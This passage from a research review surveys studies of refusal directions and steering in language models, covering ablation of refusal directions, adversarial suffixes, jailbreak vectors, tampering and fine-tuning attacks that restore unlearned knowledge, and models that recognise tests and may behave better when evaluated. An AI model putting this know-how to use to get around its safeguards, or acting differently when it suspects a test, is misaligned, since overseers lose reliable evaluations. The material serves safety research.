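All of this work concerns harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Besides crime and hate speech, they included requests with missing information, requests for things the model cannot do, and questions that treat the model as a person, similar to Rimsky's question about cereal.

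They computed a direction for each of the 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that don't. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. At the strength chosen for Gemma 2 9B, each made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. A direction computed from questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it was not human, while those from safety refusals led it to talk about harm and illegality.

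At such strengths the model refuses almost everything, which hides any differences between the directions. Removing them is more informative, and there the results varied widely:

| Model | Refusals removed by any one of the 11 directions | Refusals removed by one direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1–74% | 87% |

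Joad and colleagues could thus suppress most refusals with a single direction if they computed it from a broad enough mixture. They explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a small number of more interpretable features. Some features were active across all kinds of refusal, and others were specific to particular subjects or styles. Each of the 11 directions would then combine the shared features with a different mix of specific ones.

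The low figures for individual directions are hard to reconcile with the 2024 results. The direction from general safety refusals removed only 2% of refusals in Gemma 2 9B, yet Joad and colleagues also write that removing a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. They computed each direction from 32 prompts of each kind, a quarter as many as in the 2024 experiments, so noisier estimates may partly explain the low figures.

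In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues ask how many directions an experimenter needs to control refusal reliably. A set of directions passes their test if adding them causes refusal, removing them prevents it, and further directions bring little improvement. Incoherent answers count as failures. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

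For safety refusals, they used the 2024 contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and one dimension was enough in both models. Different ways of calculating that dimension gave different directions that worked about equally well. Wollschläger's team likewise found that many directions can have the same effect.

To study refusal in general, Wang and colleagues compared refusing and affirmative answers to the same harmless question. Even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing them failed to stop refusals, whether the request was harmful or the model had been told to refuse everything. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing them changed refusals but also made many answers incoherent. The safety direction also did little to control refusals when the model had been told to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, so the exact number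 of dimensions may not apply to others, but the difference between the two contrasts was large in both.

### A possible explanation for the weak refusal vector

Wang's general contrast resembles Rimsky's because both compare a refusing answer with a complying answer to the same question. If directions from such a contrast mostly capture what a refusal looks like, removing them may not affect the process that leads a model to refuse a harmful request. This could explain why Rimsky's vector changed multiple-choice answers, where the model reads a prewritten refusal, but had almost no measured effect on free-form answers.

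This is an interpretation, because Wang and colleagues didn't test her vector or Llama 2. Their questions were all harmless, whereas some of hers asked for help with wrongdoing. They also read the activations at the end of a full written answer, and Panickssery and colleagues read them at a single letter.

The change from subtraction to ablation might explain the difference instead. Wollschläger and colleagues also got harmful answers by subtracting an optimised direction at a single layer, which is some evidence against this explanation because it shows that subtraction can work with the right direction. A direct test would use the same harmful requests to compare ablating Rimsky's vector at every layer of Llama 2 chat with subtracting the 2024 direction at one layer. If the model still refused in the first case but complied in the second, the contrast between answers would be the likely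 cause of the weakness.

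## What internal steering shows about the strength of safety training

Rimsky made two claims in favour of testing models from the inside. She argued that if subtracting a vector easily makes a model misbehave, it would also have been "reasonably easy" to get the same behaviour with some prompt. She also argued that if small internal changes cannot make the model misbehave, this could be a stronger guarantee of safety than passing tests on prompts. She offered both as ideas to explore and did not compare steering with jailbreak prompts. Later experiments made that comparison, mostly with stronger methods than her refusal vector.

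### Do jailbreak prompts and steering change the same things?

An experimenter can set a model's activations to any values, but a prompt can change them only through its tokens. Steering may therefore create some states that no prompt can produce. Findings from steering are more likely to apply to prompts if successful jailbreaks cause similar internal changes.

Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix, a usually unreadable string that an attacker adds to the end of a request to prevent a refusal, can suppress the refusal direction in a model's activations. They tested a small chat model, Qwen 1.8B, on 128 harmful requests that it normally refuses, giving it each request with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations at the last token aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the request had no suffix or a random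 one. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

The team also looked at the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was present, their attention shifted to the suffix and they contributed much less to the refusal direction. The suffix thus had roughly the same effect as directional ablation, but through the prompt. This finding covers one model and one suffix, which the team picked because it worked.

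Rimsky, publishing as Panickssery, later studied many more jailbreaks with two colleagues. Their paper, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), covers 26 types, including role play, instructions not to refuse, requests for a Wikipedia article and optimised suffixes. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the activations for a request with the jailbreak and without it. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66.

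To test whether the vectors also had similar effects, the team took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted each vector in turn while the model answered. On average, no more than 14% of the jailbreaks still worked with any of the vectors, compared with 57% to 71% with a random vector of the same length. In Llama 2 13B chat, which the team tested on a smaller set of 37 jailbreaks, none still worked with either of the two jailbreak vectors, compared with about 80% with a random one.

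One thing the jailbreaks share is a weaker signal that the request is harmful. In most of the models, a jailbreak made the activations at the end of the request align less with a harmfulness direction. When Ball and colleagues removed that direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the subtraction, 58% of the jailbreaks still worked in Llama 2 13B, compared with none when the full vectors were subtracted. But in MPT 7B the change made little difference, and the jailbreaks that weakened the harm signal most were not the most successful ones. Some jailbreaks must therefore work at least partly in other ways.

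Both studies started from jailbreaks that already worked. They support the idea that prompts can cause changes like those caused by steering, but they don't show how hard such prompts are to find.

### How much effort the prompt takes

HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks, gives a better idea of the effort. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from several models and compared the attack success rate on 159 requests with the rates for various prompt attacks. The results for two models of similar size were very different:

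| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreak prompts | 0.1% | 28.4% |
| Prompts that another language model rewrites repeatedly | 7.5% | 58.0% |
| Suffix optimised separately for each request | 34.5% | 79.5% |
| Refusal direction removed, default system prompt | 22.6% | 79.2% |
| Refusal direction removed, no system prompt | 79.9% | 74.8% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Llama 2's default one contains explicit safety guidelines, and all the prompt attacks were run with it in place, so their results can be compared with the 22.6% figure. No prompt attack was run under the condition that produced the 79.9%.

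On Llama 2 7B, optimised suffixes worked more often than removing the refusal direction, so prompts could be as effective as changing the model internally. But finding these suffixes takes an automated search that uses the model's parameters to calculate which tokens to change. Achieving this with prompts was therefore "reasonably easy" only for someone who already had the access that steering requires. An attacker without that access could have another language model rewrite the prompts, which worked for 7.5% of requests. Ready-made prompts written by people almost never worked.

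The figure for human-written prompts probably understates what a persistent person can do, because the same general prompts were used for every request. Meta's testers, who could adapt to the model's answers, kept finding new failures, though they also chose their own requests and used Meta's definition of a violation.

The table also shows that an internal test can mislead testers about how well a model resists prompt attacks. Human-written prompts worked on more than a quarter of requests in Qwen 7B and almost none in Llama 2 7B, yet removing the refusal direction without a system prompt worked about equally well on both models. With the default system prompts, removing the direction also worked better on Qwen 7B. Testers who want to learn how well a model resists prompt attacks should therefore steer it under the conditions in which people will use it.

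### What it means when steering fails

The claim that resistance to small internal changes is a strong guarantee has a simple rationale. Suppose that rewording a request changes the activations at some layer from $h$ to $h + \delta$, and that the model behaves safely for every change up to a certain length:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Then no rewording whose effect at that layer stays within $\varepsilon$ can make the model misbehave, including rewordings nobody has thought of yet. Testing the model on prompts cannot establish this.

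The guarantee is incomplete in practice because a jailbreak may change the activations by more than $\varepsilon$, and because a tester tries only a few of the possible directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. A commenter on Rimsky's post raised a related problem of calibration, asking how much prompting effort a vector of a given strength corresponds to if it fails to break a model, and how much safer people should then consider the model.

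The post offers no way to convert one into the other. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues, comes closest to an answer. It compares 11 attacks, of which five changed the prompt and six changed the model itself. Of those six, two added perturbations to the model's internal vectors, one deleted its least important parameters, and three fine-tuned it briefly.

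The main experiments concerned unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge instead of teaching the model to withhold it. The researchers took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to forget hazardous biology and used a multiple-choice test to measure how much of that knowledge each attack brought back. Models more vulnerable to internal perturbations also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. The researchers then tried to predict how each model would do against the worst prompt attack from its results on four other attacks. Their predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and at 0.83 when the four could include attacks on the model itself.

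Internal attacks thus help to rank models by their vulnerability to prompts. However, the length of a steering vector does not show how many hours of prompting an attack would take, and a correlation between the two kinds of attack sets no upper limit on what prompts can do. An internal attack can set that limit only if it does at least as well as the best prompt attack, and Che and colleagues report this only for fine-tuning. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

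Fine-tuning probably does better because it can change parameters throughout the model, whereas the perturbations had a limited length and acted in one place. It is also a very severe test, since within 16 training steps it restored much of the forgotten knowledge for every unlearning method that had left the model useful for other purposes. A test that almost every useful model fails gives a cautious estimate, but it does little to distinguish a fairly safe model from an unsafe one.

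Even the internal perturbations in this study were a harder test than Rimsky's, because the researchers adjusted each one step by step to make the attack more effective. Rimsky's vector was a plain average that she did not optimise. If subtracting an averaged vector changes nothing, an optimised vector of the same length might still work.

### Models trained to refuse

Results on unlearning may not carry over to refusal, so Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and one to comply with everything. All the safety methods were vulnerable to tampering, and fine-tuning attacks again tended to work better than prompt attacks. With only nine models, the team found no clear correlation between the internal attacks and their five prompt attacks. The internal attacks did correlate well with Cascade, a commercial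 multi-turn attack. The evidence linking internal and prompt attacks is therefore weaker for refusal, the behaviour Rimsky studied, than for unlearning.

One of the nine models had undergone latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for changes to the activations that would make the model comply, and the model learns to refuse despite them. Earlier researchers had used this method to make models more resistant to kinds of attack that were not part of the training, and Che's team counts this model among the most jailbreak-resistant open-weight models. This gives some support to Rimsky's idea, since training against internal changes seems to help against prompts too. The training did not make the model safe from tampering, however, and a model trained this way may resist the kind of perturbation used in training but still be vulnerable to others.

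### Steering that breaks refusal by accident

Rimsky's inference also assumes that when steering stops a refusal, the cause is a weakness in the model's refusal training that a prompt could exploit too. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that vectors unrelated to refusal can also stop refusals. They steered several models in random directions while giving them harmful requests. Compliance rose from 0% without steering to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

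In the largest experiments, the team tried 1,000 random directions on each of 100 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. Llama also gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time when steered with vectors for harmless concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder. Of 1,000 such vectors, 353 produced harmful answers to at least five of the requests. One of the effective vectors represented "brand identity".

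The controls make it unlikely that these results come from garbled text or a faulty measure. The language model used to judge the answers was instructed to count incoherent ones as safe, and human reviewers who checked 100 answers it had labeled harmful agreed on 94. The 30 most effective harmless-concept vectors were also almost at right angles to the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

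In Llama 3.1 8B, though, the perturbations were three-quarters as long as the average activation vector at that layer, although the model's accuracy on general exam questions fell by less than 1%. There may be no prompt that changes the activations as a random vector of that length does, so breaking a refusal this way is weak evidence that a prompt could break it. Testers who steer with a refusal vector should therefore also try random vectors of the same length, as Ball and colleagues did.

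Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, give the refusal direction a larger role. They used the averaging method that Rimsky helped develop to compute vectors for traits such as sycophancy, and tested how these affected jailbreaks in six models, including Llama 2 7B chat. In every model but the smallest, vectors pointing away from the refusal direction made jailbreaks succeed more often, and vectors pointing towards it made them succeed less often. For one type of jailbreak in Llama 2, the correlation between a vector's alignment with the refusal direction and its effect on the success rate was −0.93.

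But when Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the effect on jailbreaks typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. The overlap predicts the damage well but directly causes only a modest part of it. They suggest that refusal may involve further directions, or that later layers may recreate the part they removed. Either would also help explain how vectors nearly at right angles to the refusal direction can stop refusals.

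Developers who steer models for ordinary purposes can unintentionally make them less safe. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors learned from harmless data, for goals such as compliance or a particular output format, also weaken refusal and make jailbreaks more successful.

### When the vector is the problem

A failed attempt to steer a model can also mislead testers into thinking its refusals are robust. In Llama 2 7B chat, subtracting the refusal vector barely changed the scores for free-form answers, but removing the 2024 refusal direction made the same model answer most of HarmBench's requests when it had no system prompt.

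Larger models may make this problem worse. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author computed a vector from the words "owl" and "hawk" to try to make each model say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. At each steering strength, the author recorded how many answers contained "owl" and how well the model solved five simple programming problems. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent before they changed their answer.

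The author worries that single-vector steering will stop working as models become more capable. That may be right, but the test used only one crude vector for each question, and the author acknowledges that a lack of skill at steering may have contributed to the result. Larger models may also store a well-known fact in more places, which would make it unusually hard to override. A safety tester who sees a model resist a poor vector can't tell whether it would also resist a better one.

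### Who can steer a model

Anyone can steer an open-weight model, but usually only the developer and any outside testers it admits can steer a closed one. Another commenter on Rimsky's post pointed out that ordinary users cannot steer GPT-4. A company can also sell steering as a feature. Korznikov and colleagues used a public service that lets customers adjust concepts inside Llama 3.1 8B, and found that turning up "brand identity" made the model comply with harmful requests.

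For a closed model, steering results matter mainly as evidence about prompts, so the weaknesses in Rimsky's inference are important. For an open-weight model, they also measure a risk directly, because people who want to misuse the model can change its internals, even permanently, without needing a jailbreak prompt. Even so, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* notes that Meta reported no attacks of this kind in its red-teaming before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

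### Looking for hidden modes

Rimsky also hoped that steering could reveal hidden goals or modes that do not show up in normal tests. A version of this problem has since appeared in practice, as some models recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* quotes the evaluator Apollo Research, which found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, recognised many of its test environments as tests. In February 2026, Apollo could not rule out that such recognition partly explained the low rate of deception it had measured in Claude Opus 4.6.

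Testers can use steering to try to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. They compute a vector from texts that look like tests and texts that don't, subtract it during an evaluation, and see whether the model behaves worse. If the model does, it may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. But the steering may also have weakened the model's safety training directly, as steering with "brand identity" did in Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the evaluation with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, though a vector for test recognition could still have side effects that random ones lack.
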